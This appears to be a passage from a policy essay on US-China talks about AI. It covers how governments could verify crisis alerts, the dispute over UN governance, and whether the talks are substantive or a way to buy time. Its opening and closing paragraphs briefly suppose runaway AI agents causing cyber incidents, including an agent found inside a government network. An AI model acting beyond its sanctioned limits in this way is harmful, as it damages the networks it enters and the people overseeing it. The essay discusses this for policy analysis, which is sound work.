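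The United States and China have also not announced any way to check whether an alert is true. Governments could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, according to a Tsinghua University text (Tsinghua CISS). An alert helps only if the other side believes it, and a government whose spies had been caught could falsely blame a runaway agent. The company's records might show what happened, but they would also reveal how its systems work, and the sender could edit them. Timing is a simpler clue. An alert that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is fairly believable, because a spy agency has little reason to reveal an operation that nobody has found.

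### Rules for everyone else

The two governments disagree much more openly about global rules. In 2024 each supported the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, an American one on safe AI systems and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. But under Trump, the United States has opposed giving the UN a larger role. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. China voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

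In September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then asked the Security Council for shared rules. Dario Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then add verification and a global alert system. The article also reports that on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

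China says it wants the UN at the center of AI governance. In July 2026 it also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries and no major Western democracies. Roytburg observes that Xi's remark about human control, which echoed speeches to the Security Council a day earlier, lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power. China has had to give up little for that role so far, because the new organization is meant to spread access to AI in developing countries, which doesn't require limits on Chinese labs. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology, an argument that also supports China's campaign against American chip controls.

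The United States has also been forming groups. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, reports emerged that it had signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive groups (Yicai).

This quarrel need not stop the two countries from dealing directly with each other. They build nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger from frontier AI, and Trump can accept a phone line to Beijing without accepting a global regulator. The quarrel does make it harder to protect third countries such as Australia. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability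 in China-US ties* (2026)), which is hard to reconcile with Trump's wish to leave everything as it is.

### Useful talks or a way to buy time

Supporters of the talks do not expect them to end the competition. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, described strategic competition as unchanged and predicted that future meetings would manage tensions and limit risks. The Associated Press found no major breakthrough in September, but some experts told it that new working groups could keep problems from escalating (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Kelly and colleagues think the priority is to get officials into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

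Skeptics in each country suspect the other of stalling. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Xi's language about "strategic stability" seemed aimed at extending the trade truce, holding off new tariffs and export controls, and gaining strategic space. In July, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to a fear of losing the race (Asia Times, 2026).

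There is little evidence that the talks have given China time to catch up in AI. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the American lead in models grew during the autumn. After the meeting, Bessent argued that American labs should keep their lead because it is the best defense against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. Beijing did get a longer tariff truce, but it might have got that without discussing AI. The talks also haven't slowed American developers, because they don't restrict what companies may build.

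So far there is more evidence that the talks are empty than that they have substance. In three years they have produced one statement on nuclear weapons that both governments published, a dialogue with no announced session since September, and a channel with no known staff or rules. The disputed agreement from Shenzhen adds little until Beijing confirms it. Still, the channel is only two months old, and the Biden administration took a year to get from the San Francisco summit to the nuclear statement in Lima.

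The channel could build trust if one of the governments used it to report something embarrassing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington is honest. If an honest government would report a hidden accident 50 percent of the time and a dishonest one 10 percent of the time, a single report would raise Beijing's estimate to about 77 percent, above the two thirds needed for cooperation in the earlier trust dilemma. These numbers are only illustrative, but one real alert would probably build more trust than another summit statement.

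A failed alert could reduce trust. If Chinese engineers found an American AI agent in a government network and then learned that Washington had known about it for three months, as could have happened in the Medicare case, Beijing would trust the United States less than if there had been no channel. The two governments should therefore promise only alerts they can deliver. They could start by naming an office on each side and making a test call, which would cost almost nothing and would not need to wait for a summit.
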